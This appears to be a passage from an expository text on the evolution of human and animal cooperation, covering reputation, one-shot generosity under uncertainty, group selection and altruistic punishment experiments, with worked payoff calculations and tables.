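Cleaner fish eat parasites off client fish but are tempted to bite the clients instead, and other clients may be watching. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported in 2006 that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen behaving cooperatively than near one whose behaviour they did not know. In a second experiment, cleaners learned to eat more of a food they liked less when a bystander's willingness to approach depended on it.

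A client that avoids a biting cleaner protects itself, gives up nothing, and has no reputation to lose by staying away, so it doesn't face the difficulty that undermines image scoring. This makes the behaviour much easier to explain than help between people, but also weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity in the full sense. Milinski calls studies of animals that watch each other only "suggestive". Song sparrows, for example, distrust neighbours they have overheard being aggressive to others.

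### Help that nobody sees

If reputation alone explained why people help, they should stop helping when nobody is watching. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, call a strategy "hypocritical" if it cooperates in public and defects in private. With b = 3 and c = 1, hypocrisy is advantageous when the chance of being found out is below one third. Yet many people help in anonymous one-shot games. As an example from outside the laboratory, *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* describes tipping in a restaurant abroad that you never plan to visit again.

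Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that nobody can be sure they won't meet someone again. Helping someone you never see again wastes c, while defecting on someone you will meet many more times loses all the cooperation that would have followed. In small groups that travelled on foot, the second loss would usually have been much larger, so natural selection should have favoured people who lean towards helping.

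Suppose the evidence suggests that a meeting is a one-off, but there is still a chance s that it will be repeated. If it is, the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability g and otherwise always defects. Compared with defecting throughout, starting with help pays if

s × g × w(b − c)/(1 − w) > c,

where w is again the chance of another round. The fraction is what mutual cooperation is worth after the first round, or 18 when repeated meetings last ten rounds on average. If the partner is sure to play tit-for-tat, helping pays as soon as the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 18.

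Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 players over 10,000 generations, pairing players at random and making half of the pairs one-shot. Each player saw an imperfect clue about whether its pair was one-shot and correctly worked out which kind was more likely. At the start, players almost never cooperated if they believed the pair was one-shot, but their probability of cooperating in that case could evolve. The table compares the condition above, using the starting values of s and g, with the rates that evolved at b = 3 and c = 1.

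| Average length of repeated meetings | Chance that a "one-off" is repeated (s) | Expected later gain from helping | Cooperation that evolved in supposed one-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 1.07 | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 2.40 | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 1.12 | 47% |

Helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff, so the helper gains on balance in all three cases, though only slightly in the first and third. In a second set of simulations, players always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing a meeting was a one-off could evolve. They came to cooperate in about 60% of actual one-off meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

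This account could also explain why people help a partner after an experimenter has told them they won't meet again, since what people say they believe may not be what guides their decisions. Consistent with this, Delton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less when the procedure visibly guaranteed anonymity than when the experimenter only promised it.

### Objections to the costly-mistake argument

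In these simulations, a player who starts by defecting must keep defecting, so one who wrongly guesses that the partner won't return loses a lot. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected that a more flexible player could defect at first and start cooperating if the partner turned up again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, conceded that this would weaken selection for one-shot help but said that selection would still favor such help.

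Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested this by rerunning the model with other strategies. The effect is easiest to see when players have no information about whether a meeting is one-off or repeated. With b = 3, c = 1 and repeated meetings of ten rounds, tit-for-tat is stable against players who always defect as long as fewer than 94% of meetings are one-offs. Against players who defect once and then cooperate, the limit drops to 63%. In a third version, Zefferman added players who forgive a single defection and others who defect in the first round and then cooperate as long as their partner does. When these first-round defectors meet a forgiving partner, they gain from the defection and lose nothing afterwards. Cooperation on the first move was then never stable, and in most simulations it virtually disappeared.

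Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication* that their model predicts this result. If defecting first is best even in a relationship that is certain to last, an agent loses nothing by mistaking that relationship for a one-off. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked only what uncertainty adds.

This reply is fair, but it means the argument explains help to strangers only if people already began long relationships by cooperating. Repeated games have many other stable outcomes. Zefferman concludes that people instead evolved to learn whatever norm prevails in their group, which would also fit the differences in cooperation between societies. He adds that direct reciprocity works poorly in groups of more than two, so the argument has trouble explaining contributions to public goods.

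Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, point out that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased, rational player would do. Given their uncertainty, the players in the table above have a higher expected payoff from helping, so their generosity isn't irrational, and the model doesn't show that evolution built a special bias into the human mind. They also point out that help to strangers does not reliably evolve if players can change their behaviour once they learn how long a relationship will last.

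It is also hard to know how often our ancestors met somebody only once. Delton and colleagues think one meeting in ten is probably far too high an estimate for hunter-gatherers, but their argument also works with much higher figures. This uncertainty therefore matters less than which strategies people could use. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) found that repeated meetings alone did not sustain cooperation in their models once players had more ways to respond to a partner.

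## Competition between groups

Within a group, defectors leave more offspring than cooperators. But a group with many cooperators may grow faster, last longer, or win more contests over land and food than a group with few. If the differences between groups are large enough, cooperation can spread even though the share of cooperators falls within every group. Biologists call this group selection.

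Martins and Nomura (2026) recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* that biologists often explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or species until the 1960s, when George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected. They argued that selfish individuals would take over from within unless groups were small, few individuals moved between them, and whole groups often died out. From the 1970s, biologists revived group selection in a form that counts both cooperators' losses within groups and their gains from competition between groups.

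### Two groups of a hundred

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Each member leaves 10 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, but helping reduces a cooperator's total by one.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
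| Offspring per defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 1,040 of 1,320 (78.8%) | 200 of 1,080 (18.5%) | 1,240 of 2,400 (51.7%) |

Defectors do better than cooperators within each group, so the share of cooperators falls in both. It still rises in the population as a whole, because most cooperators live in the first group, which leaves 240 more offspring than the second. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The example simplifies one in Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's book *Unto Others* (1998). *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys 2003) reprints the original, in which a cooperator's help goes only to the other 99 members and cooperators' final share of the population is 51.6%.

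The faster growth of the first group adds 3.0 percentage points and the losses of cooperators within the groups take away 1.3, which gives the rise of 1.7 points.

Comparing individuals gives the same result. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector in a group with 32%. The difference, 0.36, times the benefit of 5 is 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. This is Hamilton's rule with r = 0.36. With a benefit of 3, cooperators would barely increase, from 50% to 50.2%.

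### How the gain disappears

The gain may not last beyond one generation. If each group's territory has room for only 100 adults, both groups shrink back to 100 members, with about 79 cooperators in the first and 19 in the second. Cooperators then make up 48.7% of the population, a smaller share than at the start, because the first group's extra offspring found no room.

If both groups can grow without limit, the gain lasts longer. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 59% after eight generations, when 84% of the population belongs to the first group. Cooperators are declining in that group, and the overall share then falls towards zero.

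Migration makes the groups more alike. Suppose that 25 randomly chosen members of each group swap places before anyone helps. The groups then have about 65 and 35 cooperators, and the difference between the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group and in a defector's group drops from 0.36 to 0.09. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, this difference gives cooperators an advantage of 0.45, which is less than the cost of helping. Cooperators break even if about 13 members of each group swap.

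In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups regularly dissolve into one population, which then divides into new groups. This spreads the first group's extra offspring among the new groups, but cooperation can keep growing only if the new groups again differ in their share of cooperators. If the 2,400 offspring divided at random into two large groups, both would have about 51.7% cooperators, and the share would drop to 49.6% in the next generation.

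Groups with only a few founders differ by chance in their share of cooperators. If k founders are picked at random, this share is on average 1/k higher in a cooperator's group than in a defector's, because the cooperator is itself a founder. Cooperation then spreads if b/k > c, so with b = 3 and c = 1 a group can have at most two founders. The founders also have to multiply before the helping starts. Otherwise, 1/k is just the share of its own help that a cooperator gets back, and helping that leaves the helper better off isn't altruism.

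Microbes can meet this condition. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* models a cycle in which two strains settle in new places in varying proportions, grow, and mix again. One strain can become less common in every place and still become more common overall. Researchers have also examined this effect in experiments with engineered microbes. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* studies an extreme form of altruism, in which one engineered strain of the bacterium *E. coli* dies when it meets an antibiotic and releases an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down, while the other strain releases none. The dead cells can't benefit from the enzyme, so their strain can gain only if the survivors nearby are mostly copies of them. The experimenters therefore needed subgroups that grew from only one or two cells.

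The spread of defectors may even create such small groups. In the bacteria simulated in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, less of the shared product is available as defectors spread, so population density falls. Groups then become so small that some contain only cooperators. These groups grow larger than the others and restore the population, after which defectors spread again.

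### Groups that split

The two groups in the example never produce new groups. In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which groups can split. As *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) describes it, there are m groups of at most n individuals. At each step, one individual in the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group. A group that reaches full size usually loses a random member, but with a small probability q it splits in two instead, and a random group dies out to make room. Each helper loses c in payoff, and the other members of its group share the benefit b.

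If nobody moves between groups, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m.

As with networks, "favours" means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be without selection. The condition assumes weak selection and many groups with many members. It also assumes that groups split so rarely that each contains only one type by the time it splits.

A lone cooperator must therefore take over its own group first, and its descendants must then take over the other groups. Within the group, a cooperator has a disadvantage of about c, which counts roughly n times because there are n individuals to replace. Between groups, an all-cooperator group has an advantage of b − c, which counts roughly m times. Cooperation is favoured if m(b − c) > nc, which rearranges to the condition above. With b = 3 and c = 1, this becomes n < 2m, so 100 groups could have almost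 200 members each.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* expresses the result as a change in the payoff table. A player's payoff against the other type becomes a weighted average of its usual payoff, with weight n (the number of members per group), and its payoff in a group of its own type, with weight m (the number of groups). Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If m = n, the cooperator gets 0.5 instead of −1 and the defector gets 1.5 instead of 3, so cooperating is better against both types. If n = 3m, the figures are −0.25 and 2.25, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

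Migration raises the threshold. If each offspring moves to another group with a small probability λ, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. The last term is the average number of migrants that a full group sends out between one split and the next. With 100 groups of 20 and b/c = 3, this number must stay below 1.8 for the condition to hold.

The model also lets every group compete equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) point out in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that all existing models of group selection do this. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, a successful cooperative group may compete with its own daughter groups, which are just as cooperative. Siblings that stay close to home compete in a similar way.

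Local competition doesn't always hurt cooperation, though. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) placed groups along a line and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their nearest neighbours. The results affected which groups split and which died out. Defection had the advantage within groups, and also between groups if they met at random. Cooperation still survived, and reached higher levels when the games between groups had local effects. The difference is probably that these groups can help each other, so cooperative groups gain from being clustered together, as cooperators do on Nowak and May's grid.

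### Is group selection the same as kin selection?

Nowak wrote in 2006 that group selection is a different process from kin selection, and he and Traulsen challenged others to derive their condition with the methods of kin selection, which Lehmann and colleagues did. Groups consist of one type by the time they split, so relatedness within groups is at its maximum of 1 when the groups compete. Helping would then spread whenever b > c, but the first cooperators are at a disadvantage while they take over their group, which adds the term n/m to the condition.

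Lehmann and colleagues also analysed a more conventional model, in which all adults breed at the same time and then die. If a share μ of individuals migrate, helping evolves when b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nμ. Relatedness is about 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2μ). With m = 100 groups of n = 10 and 1% migrating, relatedness is 0.73, so Hamilton's rule requires b/c to be above 1.37. The group formula gives 1.3, and the small difference comes from approximations in both. Helping evolves easily in the two models because whole groups compete across the population, so relatives do not take places from one another.

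In the two-group example, adding the changes within and between groups gives a rise of 1.7 points, and so does Hamilton's rule. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* treats Hamilton's theory and modern group selection as equivalent. It criticizes microbiologists who still argue that cooperation spreads simply because cooperative groups do better, and who overlook the losses within groups.

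The remaining dispute is mostly about causes. Gildenhuys objects that Sober and Wilson's calculation uses only the numbers of offspring that altruists and non-altruists have in each group. It includes no value for the fitness of a group, and the groups do not produce further groups. On this view, altruists spread because they mostly live among other altruists, and a separate force of group selection adds nothing to the explanation. The objection has less force against Traulsen and Nowak's model, in which groups split and die out.

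Splitting the change into parts can also mislead. If cooperation in the example were replaced by a trait that gives its owner one extra offspring and does nothing for anyone else, the first group would still grow faster, but only because more of its members have the trait, and 36% of the trait's increase would show up as a difference between groups. Hardly anyone would call that group selection. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether living in the group made any difference.

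Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, of which 68 discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Twelve accepted equivalence without qualification, 14 accepted it for the mathematics but not for the explanation, 39 said it depends on the case, and three rejected it. One of the two authors did all the classifying, so the exact counts are open to argument, but outright rejection is clearly rare.

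No experiment can distinguish between the two methods when they make the same prediction. Biologists can, however, measure how uneven the groups are, how many individuals move, and who competes with whom.

### Culture and the differences between human groups

People who move to another group take their genes with them but may replace their old customs with the local ones. This can keep groups culturally different even when migration makes them genetically alike. A losing group also doesn't have to die out, since its members may join the winners or copy their way of life. Researchers call the spread of customs through competition between groups cultural group selection. According to *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, they have credited it with producing the cooperative norms that helped large human societies to form.

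In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values lay between the countries, against about 0.5% of the genetic variation. In the example of the two groups, the share between groups was 36%, and it was used as the relatedness. If human groups worked like those two, helping would spread only if its benefit were more than 12.5 times its cost using the cultural figure, or more than 200 times using the genetic one. Culture therefore gives group selection much more scope than genes do, but a benefit of three times the cost would still be far too small.

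These figures are only a rough guide, because modern countries differ from bands of hunter-gatherers and survey answers don't measure actual help. Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew came closer to measuring behaviour in a 2020 study of 759 people from four herding peoples in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembled their own. Cultural group selection predicts this, but frequent dealings between neighbours could also explain it by making them both more alike and more trusting of each other.

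*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that, in the laboratory, competition between groups sharply raised contributions in a public goods game, even when the experimenters formed new groups every round. Players also earned more on average, whereas in experiments with punishment the costs of punishing usually outweigh the gains from cooperation. However, competition between groups changes the incentives, since a contribution that helps the group win may also benefit the contributor. The result shows how people respond to such competition, but not whether it shaped human evolution.

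### Repeated encounters and group competition combined

Efferson and colleagues tested whether repeated encounters or competition between groups can explain why people help in one-shot games. In their models, two players each start with an endowment of 1. The first player gives any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount. The second player then gives something back, which is also doubled. If both give everything, each gains 1.

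A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. The simplest rules are linear, so two numbers define each one: the amount the player gives after receiving nothing and the amount it gives after receiving everything. The numbers in this table are examples.

| Type of response | After receiving nothing | After receiving everything | Two such players end up giving |
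|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 0.3 | 1 | Everything |
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 1 | Whatever the first player gave at the start |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 each |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.9 | Nothing |

Ambiguous players return more than they receive when a transfer is small and less when it is large. They prevent repeated encounters from sustaining cooperation in these models.

Suppose that everybody escalates and gives 0.8 even after receiving nothing. All players then give everything and gain 1 per encounter. A mutant that gives only 0.9 after receiving everything ends up giving 0.90 and receiving 0.98 from them, so it gains 1.06 and spreads. If the others give only 0.3 after receiving nothing, they cut back more when the mutant does. The same mutant then gives 0.83 and receives 0.88, so it gains only 0.93 and dies out. The mutant spreads if the others give more than 0.5 after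 receiving nothing, which is also the limit on generosity for forgiving tit-for-tat players when b/c is 2.

When everyone gives everything, no player ever receives nothing, so escalators that would respond to nothing by giving 0.3 behave the same as those that would give 0.8. Selection hardly acts on this difference, and the population can drift by chance past the limit beyond which ambiguous players invade. De-escalating players then displace the ambiguous ones.

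In the simplest version of the model, a single number describes a player's response, and a player that gives something when its partner gives nothing must also give everything when its partner gives everything. This rules out ambiguous strategies, and cooperation often lasts. When Efferson and colleagues allowed ambiguous strategies, cooperation still arose but never persisted. Raising the number of encounters from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and neither did making help worth four times what the helper gave up.

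### Three scenarios

Each simulated population had 40 groups of 24 individuals. In the first scenario, members of the same group met repeatedly, or only once for comparison, and groups did not compete. In the scenario with group competition, each individual played two one-shot games, one with a member of their own group and one with a member of a paired group. The two groups then sometimes competed, and the one with more resources was more likely to win and replace the other. The joint scenario added repeated encounters within groups. Efferson and colleagues ran 936 combinations of scenarios and conditions, with 50 populations for each.

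Group competition alone produced cooperation only when migration was low (8 of the 24 members moving each generation instead of 16), the richer group was very likely to win, and migration came before the games. People who move after playing take their gains with them, which leaves the cooperative group with less to fight with. Cooperation was also lower when groups stayed where they were, because winners then met their own daughter groups in later contests.

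To show that group selection was strong, one would therefore have to know which ancestral groups fought each other and who died, as well as how often they fought and how many people died.

Repeated interactions and group competition together often led to high cooperation where neither did so alone, even with 16 migrants per group, groups that never moved, and a starting population of selfish individuals. Only 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups. That would be far too little in the two-group example when help is worth only twice its cost, because cooperators there earned 1 less than their neighbours in every generation and the difference between groups had to make up for it. Escalating players who meet repeatedly don't fall behind their neighbours until the population has drifted too far, so group competition only has to favour groups that are still cooperating over groups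 where cooperation has collapsed.

Other models also combine conditional help with groups. In Zhang and Perc (2016), *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, players contribute to a public good according to what others give, and their groups sometimes fight. The winning strategy can't be exploited within its group but contributes fully when grouped with players who use the same strategy. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) concludes that costly help can spread when it is initially rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates, if it is conditional.

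Dividing a population into groups doesn't always help reciprocity, however. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* kept the total at 120 players and varied the number of groups. More groups raised cooperation when the benefit was 1.5, lowered it when the benefit was 3, and made no difference when it was 6.

### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had members of the Ngenika and the Perepka play the same game once. These two farming peoples live about 30 km apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. They knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostility between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage, and knew only which group their partner came from. Second players stated in advance what they would return for each of the six possible transfers.

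First players gave much more to partners from their own group (36 players) than to partners from the other group (37 players), with about six times the odds of a higher transfer. Second players escalated with their own group (36 players) and de-escalated with the other (34 players). In the models, only the joint scenario regularly produced this combination.

The second players' choices are the stronger evidence because second players have nothing further to gain, while a first player may give more to someone from the same group just because they expect more back. But the experiment covers only 143 people from two societies, and it can't show whether they inherited these habits or learned them.

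### Why Nowak's simulations reached the opposite result

Efferson and colleagues conclude that repeated encounters alone do not explain cooperation even between people who keep meeting, let alone in one-shot games. This would undercut the argument of Delton and colleagues that people help strangers because wrongly treating a meeting as one-off is the costlier mistake. But Nowak found in 2026 that repetition alone can lead to almost full cooperation, even when help is worth barely more than it costs. The two sets of simulations differ in several ways:

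| | Efferson and colleagues | Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in each round | Any amount, from nothing to everything | Help or don't help |
| Number of rounds | 100 or 1,000 | Endless |
| Population | 960, in groups of 24 with migration | 1,000 to 100,000, all mixing |
| Benefit relative to cost | 2 or 4 | Down to just above 1 |
| Mistakes | None in the main models, common in an extension | One in 10,000 choices |

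Population size probably isn't the main difference, since 960 individuals is close to the 1,000 with which Nowak found high cooperation. The smaller groups may matter, because Nowak's populations of 100 often failed to cooperate.

Efferson and colleagues argue that results for yes-or-no games do not carry over to games in which players can give a little less. Yet Nowak's players could also hold back slightly, by helping with a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Cooperation collapsed in a similar way in both models, when reciprocators drifted into being too generous.

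This makes mutation a likely explanation. In Nowak's successful runs, mutation was frequent and often produced extreme strategies, which kept the reciprocators varied and slowed the drift. Running the continuous game with Nowak's kind of mutation would test whether ambiguous strategies still destroy cooperation.

The answer also affects how to interpret the experiment in Papua New Guinea. Efferson and colleagues assume that people whose psychology was shaped by repetition alone would behave towards members of their own group as in a repeated game and towards outsiders as in a one-shot game. They reject repetition alone as an explanation because cooperation within groups did not last in their simulations. If repeated encounters can sustain cooperation on their own, as in Nowak's model, this explanation predicts generous reciprocity towards one's own group and stingy reciprocity towards others,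 which is what the Ngenika and Perepka showed.

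## Altruistic punishment

In the explanations so far, cooperation survives because help goes mostly to cooperators. It can also survive if defectors receive as much help as anyone else but lose something afterwards. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, a cooperator might give up another 1 to take 3 away from a partner who defects. The defector then ends up with 0 instead of 3, and the cooperator with −2 instead of −1. Two cooperators still get 2 each, so a player now does better by cooperating with such a partner than by defecting.

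If a share x of the population cooperates and punishes, these players earn an average of 2x − 2(1 − x), or 4x − 2, while defectors average 0. Punishing cooperators therefore spread if they make up more than half the population, which makes the game a stag hunt. For a punishment that costs q and takes away p, the threshold is (c + q)/(p + q), which again does not depend on b.

Economists call punishment altruistic if the punisher gives up some of their own payoff to punish and gains nothing material from it. Such punishment gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, but it leaves unexplained why anyone punishes, since a selfish player has no reason to give up one unit of payoff to hurt a defector they will never meet again.

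### One free rider among four players

Most experiments on punishment use the public goods game described earlier, in which four players start with 20 units each and every unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each player. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends up with 44 units, compared with 32 if all four had contributed, and the other three end up with 24 each.

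The players can now see each other's contributions and spend money on punishment, with each unit spent removing three from the target. Four units cancel the full gain of 12 from free riding, and a fifth makes free riding a loss. The three contributors could split the first four units at a cost of 1.33 each. Smaller offences cost less to deter, since a player who withholds five units gains only 3, which one unit of punishment cancels.

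If the same four people keep playing, even a lone punisher can gain from punishing. It costs 4 once, and if the free rider then starts to contribute, the punisher gets 32 per round instead of 24. Punishment here is self-interested, not altruistic, although each contributor would rather leave it to somebody else, like the drivers in the snowdrift game. If the group breaks up after one round, the punisher loses 4 and gains nothing. Selfish players would then never punish, and without a credible threat nobody would contribute.

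### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, published in a journal in 2000), tested this prediction with 112 students in Zurich. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the computer drew new groups before every round from the 24 people present. Nobody knew who the other members were or who had punished whom.

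In this study, each punishment point a player assigned cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. Assigning one point cost the player 1 unit, and assigning ten cost 30. One point from each of three contributors would take 13.2 units from a free rider who had earned 44, enough to make free riding unprofitable.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
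| New groups every round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it.

A punisher in the reshuffled groups might still have hoped to meet the same free rider again. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, each with six rounds with punishment and then six without. Within each set of six rounds, no two people met twice, and everyone knew it. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other reshuffled groups, and people still punished in the last round that allowed it, when they could not gain from it.

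Students punished low contributors, and punished them more the further they fell below the others. In the fixed groups, players who gave 14 to 20 units less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their income by about two thirds. Players punished for giving less than their full 20 units raised their next contribution in 89% of cases in the fixed groups and 78% in the reshuffled ones. Contributions also jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, before anybody had used it, evidently because players expected others to punish.

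Their second study, published in *Nature* in 2002, used a simpler rule in which each unit spent on punishment took three from the punished player. Again, nobody met the same person twice. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, contributions rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. About 84% of participants punished at least once in six rounds.

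These experiments provide little evidence about why people contribute without punishment, since a selfish player who fears losing 13 units will contribute too. Researchers need to explain why so many people carry out the threat.

### Anger

Fehr and Gächter suspected that people punish free riders out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine that they and two group members had contributed 14, 16 and 18 francs, and that they then ran into the fourth member, who had given 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, their anger averaged 5.7, or 3.8 if the three had given only 3, 5 and 7 francs. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected others' anger to be 6.3 and 4.2 in these two cases. This fits the idea of the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank that emotions make threats credible. Someone who gets angry enough will punish even at a loss, and anyone who expects this has a reason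 to contribute.

People's answers about how they would react to an imagined situation are weak evidence. Researchers at the University of Miami argued in 2013 that people overestimate how angry they would be. In their experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished the offender, but witnesses did not, and they felt more envy than moral anger.

Evidence for the role of anger also comes from experiments that don't rely on imagined situations. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites experiments in which people punished more often after being made angry. In another experiment, by David Dickinson and David Masclet, people punished less if they had a different way to vent their feelings.

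Anger explains a punisher's immediate motive, but not why natural selection would leave people with a temper that costs them money. Fehr and Gächter said they were not trying to explain why it evolved.

### Are punishers the same people as cooperators?

Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, define strong reciprocity as a single disposition to cooperate voluntarily if treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate. It differs from tit-for-tat reciprocity, which benefits the player in later rounds.

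People who punish low contributors do not always cooperate themselves. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* sorted people into conditional cooperators, who tended to match others' contributions, and free riders, who tended to give nothing. Both types reported similar anger at group members who gave less than they did, and the angrier people were, the more they spent on punishment. Free riders were also angrier than conditional cooperators at people who gave more than they did, and this anger is hard to describe as a wish to enforce cooperation.

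Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani used six games to separate the motives for punishment in representative samples totalling 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. The most common strategy was never to punish. Those who did punish tended to behave as if they wanted to even out earnings.

The usual experimental design makes it hard to tell whether people punish to reduce inequality or to deter free riding. Each unit a contributor spends on punishment reduces the free rider's payoff by 3, which narrows the gap between them by 2. If they start with 24 and 44, spending ten units leaves both with 14. If each unit reduced the free rider's payoff by only 1, the gap would never shrink, and a contributor who cared only about equality between the two would have no reason to punish.

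### Higher contributions, but often lower earnings

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers on incentives in public goods games and similar dilemmas. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. Punishment worked better in groups that stayed together. Incentives worked better when people had to pay to use them than when they were free, as Balliet and colleagues had predicted, reasoning that people who pay to punish seem to care about the group.

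Effects in the individual experiments in their collection ranged from clearly negative to more than 4. Some of this variation comes from how much each unit of punishment takes from its target. When Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann let one unit of punishment remove one, two, three or four units, the effects on contributions were 0.50, 1.09, 2.07 and 2.24. Deterring a full free rider takes 12 units of punishment at a rate of one to one, compared with four at three to one.

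More cooperation need not make anyone richer, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. When membership was fixed, groups that could punish earned more from the fourth round on and finished about 20% ahead. When members were reshuffled, they earned more only in the last two rounds.

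Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, studied when the gains from punishment exceed its costs. They varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

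Alsobay and colleagues first tested 320 conditions, in which punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. They then compared 20 new settings with and without punishment, playing each version 8 to 12 times. Contributions rose from 74% to 82%, while earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop barely distinguishable from chance. Earnings rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable of these settings and fell from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable. These extremes partly reflect chance, and the researchers estimated that 37% of the variation came from real differences between settings. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect. Punishment was also more effective in longer games, but how much more depended on whether groups could communicate.

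Punishers may do badly even when cooperation rises. In 2008 Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak added a costly punishment option to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People cooperated more but earned no more on average. Those who earned the most rarely punished and mostly answered defection with defection, as tit-for-tat players do. The correlation between punishing and earning less may arise partly because people who met more defectors both earned less and punished more.

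In some models, punishment can also reduce cooperation. Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013), in *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*, simulated a network where a few players have many more neighbours than the rest. Such networks favour cooperation even without punishment, because many players copy successful cooperators who have many neighbours. But when cooperators punish, those with many neighbours lose some of their own payoff for every defector around them. Punishment reduced cooperation when the punisher lost more than about 54% of what the target lost. Under the usual one-for-three rule, the punisher loses 33% of what the target loses, which is below this threshold.

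### Cooperators who do not punish

Suppose two of the three contributors in the four-player game punish the free rider, spending 2 each. They end up with 22, while the third contributor, who left it to them, keeps 24. This is the second-order problem: punishment is itself a contribution to the group, and a player can free ride on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, and with one unit of punishment removing three, the payoffs are:

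| Payoff to the row player | Partner punishes defectors | Partner only cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and punish | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Only cooperate | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Cooperators who don't punish earn more than punishers when there are defectors, and the same when there are none. Punishers can keep defectors out, but they can't keep out these cooperators, whose share can grow by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, a defector earns more than the 2 that everyone else earns and can invade. Tit-for-tat players have the same problem with unconditional cooperators.

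One answer is to punish those who fail to punish. People sometimes do this, as in an experiment with students in India and Britain where third parties who let a defector off could lose money to other third parties. But this only moves the problem up a level, since somebody must also give something up to punish the non-punishers.

### Punishing is cheap when defectors are rare

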